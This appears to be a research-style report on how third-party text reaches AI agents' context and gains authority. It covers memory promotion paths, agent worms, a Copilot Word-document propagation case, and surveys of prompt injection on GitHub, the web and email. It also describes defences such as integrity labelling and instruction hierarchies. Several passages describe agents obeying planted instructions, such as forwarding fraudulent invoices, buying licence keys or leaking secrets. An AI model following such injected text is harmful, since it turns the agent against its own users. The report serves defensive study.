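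An assistant that runs entirely on a vendor's servers is harder to examine, because the developer never sees the requests. The developer can plant a marker in an email or a file and ask the assistant to repeat it. If the assistant repeats the marker, the text must have reached it. If it doesn't, the developer learns little, because the model may have received the text without mentioning it.

### Sources that appear later

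Some harnesses find new sources during a run. When Claude Code opens a file in a folder, it looks for memory files and skills nearby and loads what it finds. So if the agent downloads and opens an archive, it may load instructions from a file that was not on the computer when the run began. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent can also search for skills online and install them.

A list made before the run cannot name these files, so the inventory needs rules for sources as well as for writers, such as "any memory file in a folder that the agent opens". A record of the run can then supply the details. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the code of agents that run on users' own machines, concludes that the code alone does not contain all the facts an auditor needs. It proposes recording each time the harness builds a prompt, writes to memory or calls a tool. However, such a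 record reveals a new source only after the harness has loaded it.

An inventory also becomes outdated when somebody adds a tool, which brings in a new description, new results and often a new vendor. Tools are easy to find. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. An automated inventory can miss an addition. The paper's own detector, which searches computers for agents that a company hasn't approved, reads the configuration files in the user's profile, so it does not find tool servers declared only in a project's folder.

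Updates to the harness cause the same problem. Li and colleagues examined one version of each harness. After they reported their findings, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions that address them, so the published lists for those three may already be wrong in places. CORA saves each successful recipe, so a developer could easily repeat the marker tests after every update. The tests would show whether a known source had changed its role or disappeared, but finding new sources would mean reading the code again.

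### Asking vendors for a context manifest

Much of this work reconstructs information that the vendor could publish. Li and colleagues propose that vendors release a context manifest listing every context source, with its role, scope and loading rules. They model it on the software bill of materials (SBOM), which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines as a nested inventory of the elements that make up a piece of software. When a widely used component has a flaw, a company can search its SBOMs to find which of its products contain that component. It could search context manifests in the same way to find which products load a flawed memory file or type of skill.

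A manifest would help most with closed harnesses, where customers have few other ways to learn what the agent loads. Vendors could update it with each release, which would partly solve the problem of outdated lists. Customers would have to trust the vendor's list, but they could check individual entries with markers wherever they can capture requests.

As of early December 2026, no harness vendor is known to publish a full context manifest, but there are related proposals. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would cover system prompts, the initial contents of memory, and connected tool servers, but it offers no working tool and the format is not a standard. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes a bill of materials for tool servers that would record the descriptions a server shows to the agent and whether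 each tool is a source or a destination for data.

Some products exist, but they do a different job. *AgentFlow* (2026) cites tools from Cisco and Drako that produce bills of materials for AI systems or agents. SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026) reports that in April Manifold Security launched a platform that maps how an agent's components connect with each other and with outside systems. The platform is called Manifest, but it is a tool customers use to investigate agents, not a disclosure by the companies that make them.

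Governments have asked for parts of such an inventory. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of minimum elements for an AI system's SBOM. One element, "system data flow", covers the connections between components, including outside services and web searches. A vendor that filled it in carefully would disclose that an agent reads the web. But most of the elements concern models, datasets and infrastructure, and none covers memory files, message roles or scopes. Even this more limited disclosure is at an early stage. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) was still proposing ways for policymakers to encourage it.

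The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, comes closer in practice. It tells organisations to keep a registry of third-party components and to restrict agents to approved tools and versions. It also recommends logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and regularly checking the registry of agents against those actually running. An organisation that did all this would have much of the information needed for an inventory of sources, but the guidance doesn't include recording who can write to them.

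Vendors could not list who can write to each source. Google could state in a manifest that Gemini CLI searches subfolders for memory files, but only the organisation running the tool can find out who can add files to those subfolders.

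## How does one writer's text come to carry someone else's authority?

Even a correct list of who can write to each source leaves people out, because agents write to sources as well as read them. If the office assistant saves a note from a hotel's web page in its memory file, the harness will load the hotel's words at the next launch in the same role as the manager's notes. The harness assigns roles based on where it finds text, so copied text takes on the authority of whoever normally writes in the new location.

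### The graph of effective writers

A developer can find the missing people by drawing a graph. Each context source is a point, and an arrow runs from source A to source B if some agent can read A and then write to B. The effective writers of a source are its direct writers, plus the direct writers of every source from which a chain of arrows leads to it. If D(s) is the set of people who can write to source s directly, the set of its effective writers is

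E(s) = D(s) ∪ D(t₁) ∪ D(t₂) ∪ …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are all the sources from which the arrows lead to s.

Take a reduced version of the office example. The manager's assistant reads web pages, the shared folder and its own memory file, and it can write to the folder and the memory file. The company's accountant, who is one of the folder's twelve editors, has a second assistant with no web access. It reads the folder and keeps a memory file of its own. The arrows between different sources are then:

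- web pages → manager's memory file
- web pages → shared folder
- shared folder → manager's memory file
- manager's memory file → shared folder
- shared folder → accountant's memory file

| Source | Direct writers | Effective writers |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish a page | Anyone who can publish a page |
| Shared folder | The manager and the twelve editors | The manager, the editors and anyone who can publish a page |
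| Manager's memory file | The manager | The manager, the editors and anyone who can publish a page |
| Accountant's memory file | The accountant | The manager, the editors and anyone who can publish a page |

The accountant's assistant can't open a web page, but a stranger's text can still reach its memory in two steps. Removing a single arrow may not help much. If the developer stops the manager's assistant from saving web text to memory, the text can still get there through the shared folder. The developer would also have to keep web text out of the folder or stop the assistant from making notes on what it reads there.

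The graph gives an upper limit. An arrow means that text can pass, but a summary may leave out the part that mattered.

A user's actions can give someone else's text the user's authority. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes web links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt tells the assistant to remember a certain company as the best in its field. Clicking the link sends the prompt to the assistant, so the assistant never has to read the page. Microsoft found many real attempts to do this.

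### Promotion to a more trusted role or a longer life

A fetched web page normally has the tool role and lasts for one session. If the agent copies its text into a project's memory file, the harness will load that text in every later session on that project, possibly in the user or system role. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* treats the change in role and the change in duration as separate kinds of promotion. In its notation, text passes from a source (s₁, ρ₁, σ₁) to a source (s₂, ρ₂, σ₂), where s₂ is the same as s₁ or similar to it. The text gains a more trusted role if ρ₂ > ρ₁ and a longer-lasting scope if σ₂ > σ₁.

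Li and colleagues paired the sources they had confirmed in each of the 12 harnesses and kept every pair in which a move from one source to the other would raise the role, the scope or both. This gave 1,761 candidate paths: 940 that raised only the role, 640 that raised only the scope and 181 that raised both. All 12 harnesses had at least two paths that raised both. The count leaves out moves between sources of equal standing, which also belong in a graph of effective writers.

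They then ran each path in two rounds. In the first, the lower source contained a harmless test instruction, and CORA, their analysis tool, checked whether the agent copied it into the higher source. For the second, CORA deleted the original and relaunched the agent with an unrelated task, such as summarising the project. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the instruction carried over into the second round on 1,315 paths (74%). On 1,034 paths (58%), the agent also followed it, for example by adding a tag to its reply.

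The smaller GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same results, at 73% and 58%, so the stronger model gave no real protection in this test. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 let the text through on 71% of the 51 paths and acted on it in 61%. Some attempts failed regardless of the model because certain sources load only if the user has turned on a feature or installed a plugin, and text in a lower source could not always make that happen.

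Li and colleagues regard their figures as a lower limit, because CORA used one simple template and a human attacker could write something more persuasive. But rates may also be lower in practice, because a model has little reason to refuse a request for a harmless tag and might well refuse a request to do damage. The 74% is therefore more informative than the 58%, since it shows how easily text gains authority regardless of the request it contains.

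### From one agent or user to the next

The same movement can happen between agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* followed planted text through its three test frameworks. From one message in a shared channel, the text reached three agents in a row with no further human action, including in a test that combined different frameworks. In another test, an agent with few permissions passed the text to one that could run code, which acted on it with its own, greater permissions. The models were small and are now old (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so their perfect compliance is weak evidence of how current models would behave.

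In one of those frameworks, the researchers also turned off messaging and file writing, in effect removing arrows from the graph. Turning off messaging stopped the text from spreading but left it in the agent's files. The text still spread when they turned off only file writing, though it did not stay. Preventing both required turning off both features, which left the agent unable to do its normal work.

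Måløy (2026), in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, demonstrated that hidden text in one Microsoft Word document could spread to others through Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. In his example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted but compromised website and gives it to Copilot as source material for a financial report. Copilot changes some of the company's own figures and copies the hidden text into the new report. When a colleague later uses that report as source material, the same thing happens, even though neither the website nor the original file is involved.

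According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, the text spreads only when somebody drafts or edits a document with Copilot while an affected file is in Copilot's context. That should slow the spread, but it also means that every new copy arrives in a report from a known colleague, perhaps in a folder that only employees can edit.

Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. An editing feature released in April stopped the attack's original wording from working, but a version with a different task worked within days. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded Copilot's model to GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the spread with GPT-5.6, the newest model then available. He published his findings on 28 July, after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft, but left out the text of the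 attack. He wrote that no robust fix for this class of problem was available.

According to The Next Web, Microsoft said its defences block malicious instructions "at multiple points" and advised customers to treat unknown content with caution and review what Copilot produces. A careful reviewer might notice a wrong figure but is unlikely to notice the text that spreads, because Word does not visibly display it.

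Microsoft had already set itself a higher standard for agents' memory. *Guarding AI memory* (June 2026) says a service should store a memory only if it reflects what the user wanted and carries a record of where it came from. It also says deterministic software should enforce the boundaries. Copilot already logs when a memory changes, and Microsoft describes full tracing, from the source text to its effect on later conversations, as a goal. A Word report that Copilot has drafted has the same role in the graph as a memory file, so there is a good case for recording its origins in the same way.

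### No more trusted than the least trusted parent

If text carried a label showing how trustworthy it is, moving the text to a more trusted place would not make it more trusted. Biba set out rules for such labels in 1977. His model gives every program and every piece of data a level of integrity, or trustworthiness. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) restates the model's two rules and applies them to agents. A program that reads data below its own level drops to that level, and no program may write to anything above its level. If the office assistant opens an unknown web page, it drops to the page's level and may no longer write to the manager's trusted notes.

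Derived text is no more trusted than its least trusted source. A summary of the manager's notes and a stranger's web page gets the web page's trust level, however much of it comes from the manager. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies this rule to agents' memory and lets only the memory's owner raise a trust level again. It also identifies two problems that older operating systems with trust labels did not have. An untrusted model produces the derived text, and restoring a saved state of the agent can bring back old text that should have lost its authority.

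*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* argues that nobody can decide in general whether a text influenced an agent's later decision. Its defence therefore marks everything an agent writes after reading untrusted text, even though a web page often has no effect on what the agent writes next. The mark stays until a procedure outside the model clears the output. The model can't clear its own output, because the untrusted text may have influenced its judgement.

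### How MemLineage applies and relaxes the rule

In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) built a memory system that follows Biba's rule but can make exceptions for weak influence. They start from the fact that a digital signature proves only who wrote a memory. If an assistant summarises a stranger's page, the summary carries the assistant's valid signature.

MemLineage therefore stores each memory with a signature, a risk level and a list of parents, which are the texts that were in the agent's context when it wrote the memory. The levels run from 0 for trusted text to 3 for text from outside. Each parent p of a memory c also has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much it influenced c. The level of the new memory is

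level(c) = the highest level(p) among all parents with w(p, c) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. If every parent has a weight of 1 and τ is below 1, this is Biba's rule. The relaxed version has a second language model estimate the weights, and parents with little influence then drop out. With τ at 0.3, an outside page with a weight of 0.5 makes the memory untrusted, while a page with a weight of 0.2 leaves no trace. The agent can still use untrusted memories to answer questions, but a separate check can refuse sensitive actions that depend on them.

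Ouyang and Hou compared three set-ups on three scripted attacks. Without a defence, all three attacks succeeded. Signatures alone stopped an attack from an unregistered writer, but failed when the text came in through an approved route and when the agent had written it as a summary. MemLineage stopped all three attacks. Each result is a single yes-or-no check with a scripted agent, so the results don't estimate how often MemLineage would fail in use. MemLineage gave every parent a weight of 1 in this comparison, so the main result is evidence for the strict rule but not for the exceptions.

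They also tested live models, which summarised an outside document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10 (20%). Neither did so with MemLineage, and GPT-5.2 never did so with or without it. With so few trials, the true failure rate for GPT-5.3-Codex under MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

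A separate test of the threshold shows the risk of relaxing the rule. Ouyang and Hou assumed that the estimated weight shrinks each time an agent summarises its own summary, from 0.9 at the first step to 0.44 at the third and 0.22 at the fifth. With the threshold τ at 0.3, the untrusted label survived three steps but not five. Of the thresholds they tried above zero, only 0.1 kept the label for all five steps. A developer who tested a single summary would choose too high a threshold for an agent that keeps rewriting its notes. The weights came from a formula, so nobody knows yet how quickly a real model's estimates would shrink.

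If no parent passes the threshold, MemLineage treats the memory as trusted. This helps an attacker who can get the scoring model to rate a page as unimportant. The memory is also treated as trusted if the harness fails to record a parent. Developers can choose a stricter setting that refuses any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parents. In an analysis of four ordinary tasks, that setting blocked one, in which a user had saved a reminder to send an email and the agent later tried to send the email.

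### When everything ends up untrusted

In the small office graph, the general public is among the effective writers of every source. Under Biba's rule, a few days of ordinary work could leave every source marked as untrusted, and a label that applies to everything doesn't help decide what to allow. *Kairos* (2026) raises this objection to systems that label an agent's whole context. It argues that because nobody can yet track individual values through a language model, coarse labelling "taints much of what it emits".

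Ouyang and Hou tested 13 sensitive actions, such as payments and emails, in contexts that mixed trusted and untrusted text. A check on the context as a whole blocked all 13. A check on where each value in the action came from allowed 9, none of which used a value supplied by the attacker. For example, a payment could proceed if the recipient came from a trusted bill, even with a stranger's note in the same context. These cases were scripted too, but they suggest that much of the blocking comes from labelling too much text at once.

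A developer can also limit how much of the agent reads untrusted text. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets an agent hand a web page to a sub-agent, whose answer comes back in a labelled container. The main agent keeps its level as long as it does not look inside. This works well if the main agent only has to pass the answer on, but less well if it needs the answer to decide what to do next. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes another approach, permissive analysis, which identifies the inputs that mattered and regenerates the output from those alone. The new output can then have a less restrictive label, but this takes extra work and requires trusting the analysis to pick the right inputs.

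Sometimes a person has to decide that a text is good enough to use. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) includes a formal step for this, called endorsement, which deliberately weakens the integrity guarantee but keeps the confidentiality guarantee. Informal endorsement can go wrong, as in the Word case, where the employee who shares the report vouches for all of it, including text they have never seen.

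The approval would be safer if it covered one exact text. *Agent libOS* does this for data that leaves the agent. Each approval works once, for particular content going to a particular destination, and is tied to the versions of the sources behind it. The same design could limit approvals that raise a memory's level. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that attackers can manipulate a record of parents. It ties authority to a text's origin and raises that authority only when at least two independent principals agree. The principals must use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate administrative domains. But two colleagues using separate channels could still both be repeating the same altered report.

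Validated extraction avoids having to approve free text. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, new material enters trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format and passes a check for planted instructions, which rules out a summary in the model's own words. Together with the paper's other measures, this rule blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated in the one framework where they tried it. They report that normal work continued but give no figures for how much the agent could still do. For the office assistant, a hotel entry might have fields for the price and date and a choice between "refundable" and "non-refundable". A request to forward the company's invoices would not fit any of these, but a false price would still fit the price field.

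## Who is writing instructions for agents now, and why?

The graph of effective writers shows whose text could reach an agent, but not how many of those people are trying to instruct one. Two large surveys, one of GitHub and one of the open web, have counted text that people address to AI. In both, most of it came from the people who run the project or website, and very little of it was meant to steal anything. For email, the evidence is limited to a few campaigns that security companies have described, which were mostly fraud.

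### Whose agent reads the text

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026), Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo of the security company Radware searched 142.7 million issues (bug reports or requests), pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and comments on GitHub. About 95 million of these are a complete record of the public issues and pull requests opened between June and September 2026. The rest come from a partial archive that goes back to August 2025 and includes comments. Nakibly and Babo also checked the README files, or introductory pages, of the two million most popular projects.

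They separate these places by who writes there and whose agent reads the result:

| | README files | Issues, pull requests and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | The project's maintainers | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| Whose agent reads | Visitors' agents | The maintainers' own agents |
| Likely victim of an attack | A visitor | The project |

An attack in a README requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users, so Nakibly and Babo expected most attacks to be in issues and pull requests. They found 43 there and 4 in READMEs. But attacks were more common per item in READMEs, at 2 per million compared with 0.3. With only four README attacks, two of them in renamed copies of the same projects, this is weak evidence about maintainers in general.

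An instruction can be harmless or hostile depending on who wrote it. A project may tell its own triage agent, which sorts new issues, to skip a certain issue, but it is an attack if an outsider tells that agent to skip a security check. Nakibly and Babo define an attack by its victim, so hidden text counts, no matter who wrote it, if it tries to turn someone else's agent against the people that agent works for. In one README attack, the project's own lead developer had hidden an encoded request for visitors' language models to buy certain tokens.

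The definition doesn't depend on the writer's intentions. Six of the 43 attacks tried to send data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Nakibly and Babo counted these six because the services can receive real secrets, but left out tests that owners ran on their own agents and 11 harmless probes that were clearly labelled or recognisable as tests.

### Who wrote it?

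Nakibly and Babo extracted the HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display, and removed the routine markers that GitHub apps leave. A fast AI model then screened the rest, and a stronger one re-examined what the first had flagged. This left 13,141 items that seemed to contain instructions for an AI agent.

Of the 13,141 items, 7,890 (60%) contained only template text, so the account that posted them had not written the instructions. A template is a form that many projects supply for new issues or pull requests, and maintainers often put guidance in it as hidden comments. GitHub copies the whole template into each new item under the name of whoever opened it. If a template asks agents to identify themselves, a naive count includes that request once for every pull request and attributes it to the contributor who opened it.

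To find these, Nakibly and Babo downloaded every version of the projects' templates since August 2025. They treated hidden text as a match if it was the same as a template comment, if one largely contained the other, or if the two shared at least 85% of their distinct words. They didn't discard all repeated text, which would have been easier, because an attacker can also post the same text many times.

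They then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand and confirmed 2,281, in 435 projects. The AI models had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 as attacks, but only 32 of those were attacks. The manual review found 11 more under a different label, for a total of 43. A fully automated survey would therefore have reported more than twenty times the actual number of attacks.

### What people write on GitHub

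| Use | Confirmed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) | A note that one agent has claimed a task |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 (16%) | A request for code reviews in Japanese |
| Defending against or restricting agents | 345 (15%) | A request to leave one section to a human |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 (2%) | A request for the agent's credentials |

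The largest group is coordination text, which was not in the researchers' original plan. Some projects run several agents that use hidden comments as a shared notepad. In one project, an agent claims a task by posting a hidden comment, waiting eight seconds and rereading the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the task. Project owners, members and other insiders posted 94% of the coordination text. Five projects account for 56% of it, so the total reflects a few heavy users more than GitHub as a whole.

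About 40% of the steering text sets the language, tone or format of a team's own AI reviewer. Another 11% consists of plans that people wrote for an agent and hid from human reviewers. Promotion makes up 6%, including one project's request that agents add its promotional header to files, even in other people's projects. Nakibly and Babo count this request as steering, although it arguably works against the agent's user, so the boundary between steering and attacks is not sharp.

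Most defensive text is written to manage agents rather than catch them. In the complete four-month record, 56% of it asks agents to leave part of a pull request to a human, and about 32% asks them to identify themselves. Only 4% sets a trap, such as asking for an odd title that reveals a machine wrote the contribution.

The attackers wanted secrets in 19 cases and a false verdict in 8, for example that an issue had already passed review. In the other 16, they wanted the agent to do a job for them. Eleven of those 16 came from one account, which tried to get agents to follow it and promote its projects. The attackers seem to have chosen their targets carefully. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project runs, and 9 named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the project's files. The accounts had a median age of 2.8 years,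 which suggests they were not throwaways.

On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact. Only one of the projects under attack had removed the text. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue.

### What people write on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as those telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. They also looked for the phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. After checking the matches, they confirmed 15,387 instances.

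Only the 12,075 instances from Common Crawl show how common the practice is, because the researchers searched the other two sources specifically for these phrases. Those instances amount to about 10 per million addresses and appear on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). The GitHub rate is about 16 per million items.

| Who placed the text | Instances in Common Crawl | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
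| Site operators | 9,731 (80.6%) | 179 |
| Contributors of hosted content, such as job postings | 2,124 (17.6%) | 25 |
| Commenters and other users | 220 (1.8%) | 81 |

Commenters account for a negligible share of the instances but 81 of the 285 hosts (28%). An operator can add a line to every page of a site with one setting, while a commenter normally has to post each one. The instance count therefore overstates how many separate operators are writing instructions.

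Many instructions have more than one purpose, so the categories of motive overlap. The largest category is disruption, with 8,894 instances, in which the writer usually asks the model to output random numbers or nonsense. Writers tried to protect personal information or copyrighted work in 4,093 instances. In 3,096, they tried to expose bots, often by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply. They promoted a product, a source or a job candidate in 1,521, and tried to extract secrets or a system's instructions in 13. In 2,632 instances, Khodayari and colleagues could tell that the writer wanted to override the model's task but not why.

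Much of this seems to be a dispute between site owners and the companies that scrape their content. An owner who feeds nonsense to a scraper may regard it as self-defence, but it could well count as an attack under the GitHub study's definition, since it works against whoever runs the scraper. The 2% share of attacks on GitHub therefore has no direct equivalent on the web.

Ordinary criminals also write instructions for agents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns whose operators had pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would find them. One page posed as documentation for a programming library and contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. It was also designed to cheat human developers. The other imitated DeBank, a service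 that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one.

### Email

Mailboxes are private, so most evidence on email comes from companies that filter it. These companies see only their customers' mail and sell protection against the threats they report, which is a reason for caution about how common they make those threats sound.

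People who hide text in email often want to fool a security filter, not an assistant. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026), who work for the email security company Sublime Security, wrote in June that "almost all" of the prompt injection they had been seeing tried to make AI security tools judge a message harmless. Some hidden text contains no instructions. In one example from Sublime Security, the attacker had copied in part of an unrelated newsletter that filters were known to accept.

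Analysts at Microsoft (2026) searched email for instructions written in characters that mail programs don't display. They mainly found finance-themed phishing that used the characters to get past filters. The first version of their search also picked up the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. Hidden text in an email is therefore weak evidence that the sender meant it for an agent.

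In October 2026, two companies described emails that clearly addressed an AI assistant. Barracuda had already included prompt injection among the email threats in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025), published in July 2025. On 7 October 2026, it published an analysis of a phishing campaign aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the analysis. The emails contained a password-protected attachment for the person and hidden text for their assistant. If the person overlooked the email, the hidden text could lead the assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

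Sublime Security observed the second campaign on 22 October, as Trent (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and appeared to come from their own company's founders or chief executive. They contained invoices for about $88,000 from a company the attacker was impersonating, along with hidden instructions for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message, with the invoice unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address. If an agent obeyed, the invoice would arrive from the controller's own mailbox and look more credible than a stranger's email, though the agent itself would not have paid anything or leaked any secrets.

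The terms in these reports may confuse readers who know the research literature. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" for emails meant to make an agent act and "indirect" for those meant to change a security tool's verdict. Researchers would call both indirect, because the attacker isn't the person using the AI in either case.

### How often it works

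Three of these sources report how often models complied with text that people had really posted:

| Test | The model's job | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nakibly and Babo: 43 attacks from GitHub, 5 models | Sort issues, review code or do similar work with simulated tools | 19% for one small model, none for the other four |
| Khodayari and colleagues: 100 instructions from the web, 13 models | Summarise the page | 3.9% on plain text (8.0% for small models), 0.2% to 1.1% in other formats |
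| Zscaler, as Mascellino reports: the false documentation page, 26 models | Work as an autonomous agent on the site | 4 of the 26 models made the payment |

These percentages measure different things. Zscaler's is a share of models, while the other two are shares of attempts. A model failed the web test if it followed the instruction in its answer, but failed the GitHub test only if it requested a harmful action. Sublime Security also tested several models on the October invoice email, but Trent gives no rates. Some models never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised it and advised reporting the email.

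GPT-5.6 Luna, the small model in the GitHub test, complied with 8 of the 43 attacks. Seven of the eight targeted triage agents, which run on every new issue, and a project might well choose a small, cheap model for that job. Forged verdicts worked in 4 of 8 cases and attempts to steal secrets in 4 of 19. The four models with no failures were tested only once on each attack, so the result doesn't show that they are immune. A model that complied with one attack in twenty would have about a one-in-nine chance of resisting all 43.

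An agent that resists an attack can still fail to do its job. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, compared with 6 when the hidden text was removed. That might be enough for an outsider who only wants to keep an agent from sorting an issue.

On the web, page format mattered a great deal. When software reduces a page to plain text, an instruction hidden from visitors looks like any other sentence. Formats that keep the page's structure also keep signs that the text was hidden. But the lowest figure, 0.2%, is for the complete server response, which was so long that models failed to produce a usable answer in 25.8% of runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

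All of these rates are far below the 74% that Wu and colleagues achieved with emails written specifically for mail agents. One likely reason is that much of the text people post is crude. On the web, 54 templates account for 95% of the instances, and most of them bluntly tell the model to drop its task. Even with the same models, the rates could rise if attackers wrote their instructions more carefully.

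### What the counts miss

The GitHub study covers only hidden text. It does not count requests that attackers make openly in issues, or anything in code, commit messages or agents' instruction files. Its comments come only from the archive, which by August 2026 held about 2% of the volume of new issues. Almost half of the coordination text was in comments, so the true amount is probably much larger. The manual review could remove false alarms but could not recover anything the AI models had missed.

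The web study can find visible text, but only if the text contains a phrase on its list. It misses most other languages, unusual wording, text inside images and pages that show their instructions only to certain agents. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instances tried to override the model's task, but many of their search phrases describe such attempts, so the figure partly reflects the choice of phrases.

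The choice of method may also partly explain why the web appears full of disruption and GitHub full of coordination. Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub text with a similar list of phrases, and 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection. Such a list would also miss a coordination marker that consists of a task number and a time.

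Neither study covers private mail, shared files or company chats, so for the office assistant with its inbox and shared folder, the counts describe only what it might find through web search. They also leave out writers who influence an agent without instructing it, such as someone who falsely claims that a manager has approved a refund.

### Markers that anyone can copy

Coordination text is growing faster than the other kinds. Between June and September 2026 it rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects using it rose from 11 to 69. Attacks showed no clear trend.

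This growth gives attackers a new opening, because the markers are plain text in public threads. If an agent or a script acts on a marker without checking who posted it, anyone who can comment can trigger the same action by typing that marker. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers, in 10 projects, that record an approval, a change that is ready to merge or a bypassed check. An attacker would gain the most from forging these.

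So far the risk is theoretical. Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the programs that read the markers check who wrote them, and they saw no attack that copied a marker a project really uses. In the closest case, an attacker falsely told a Microsoft project's triage agent that the issue had already passed review, using a note format the attacker had invented.

A project could remove all hidden comments before its agents read anything, as GitHub does for its Copilot cloud agent. This would have stopped all 43 attacks, but it would also have deleted the other 98% of the findings, including projects' own markers and notices. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author instead of by format. The project would remove hidden text written by outsiders, keep hidden text from its own members and bots, and accept a marker only from accounts it trusts. For anything that grants permission, they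 prefer a visible label or status that only maintainers can set.

Their data show that filtering authors takes some care. GitHub labels each author's relationship to a project, but it lists members who keep their membership private only as "contributors". Of the 1,519 coordination findings, 299 (20%) came from project leads with that label. Rejecting contributors would lose these findings, but accepting contributors would let in anyone whose code the project has ever used. An explicit list of trusted accounts avoids the problem if somebody keeps it up to date.

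Templates cause a different problem, because they put the project's words under an outsider's name. A filter that checks only the account would delete the project's own notices from every outside pull request. The filter could also compare hidden text with the project's templates, as the census did, but it should require an exact match. An 85% overlap is good enough for counting, but it would let an attacker reverse a long notice's meaning by changing a few words.

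Filtering by author also identifies only the account that posted the text. If a triage agent quotes an outsider's issue in its own comment, any hidden text in the quotation appears under the project bot's name, and the filter will keep it.

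## Which writers' instructions should an agent follow?

However well a project filters hidden comments, the agent will still read plenty of third-party text because it needs that text to do its work. The model then has to decide which instructions in the text to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for this and train their models on them. The rules are clear about a stranger's demand that is unrelated to the task, but less clear about an instruction that a stranger wrote and the user wants carried out.

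### OpenAI's levels of authority

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sorts instructions into five levels:

- root: fixed rules that nobody can override
- system: rules that only OpenAI can set
- developer: instructions from the company or person building on the model
- user: instructions from the person using the product
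- guideline: defaults that context alone can override

A higher level overrides a lower one, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. A category called "no authority" sits below all five levels and contains tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages, and any quoted or untrusted text in other people's messages. The model should ignore instructions in this category unless somebody with authority has delegated some of that authority to the text. For example, if a user asks the assistant to follow the steps on a company wiki page, the steps have authority because the user's request covers them.

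*On OpenAI's Model Spec* gives the 2024 version's ranking as platform, developer, user, tool. The ranking no longer includes tool text, but this probably changed little in practice, because OpenAI was already telling models to treat instructions in attachments and tool outputs as information.

OpenAI replaced the 2025 text on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Third-party manipulation, previously listed under misaligned goals, is now a separate category of risk. OpenAI also moved the duty to control side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how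 conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Memories can contain a stranger's words, so this guidance matters for third-party text too.

In the 2025 version, an instruction's level depends on where it appears, so unquoted text in a user's message has the user's authority even if the user pasted it from a website. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes a list of productivity tips that ends with a request to search the user's email for sensitive numbers and forward them. In the recommended reply, the model drafts the email the user wanted, mentions the extra request and asks whether the user meant it. The ranking would wrongly give that request the user's authority, so the model has to use a separate rule for instructions of unclear origin, which is to ask before doing anything with serious consequences.

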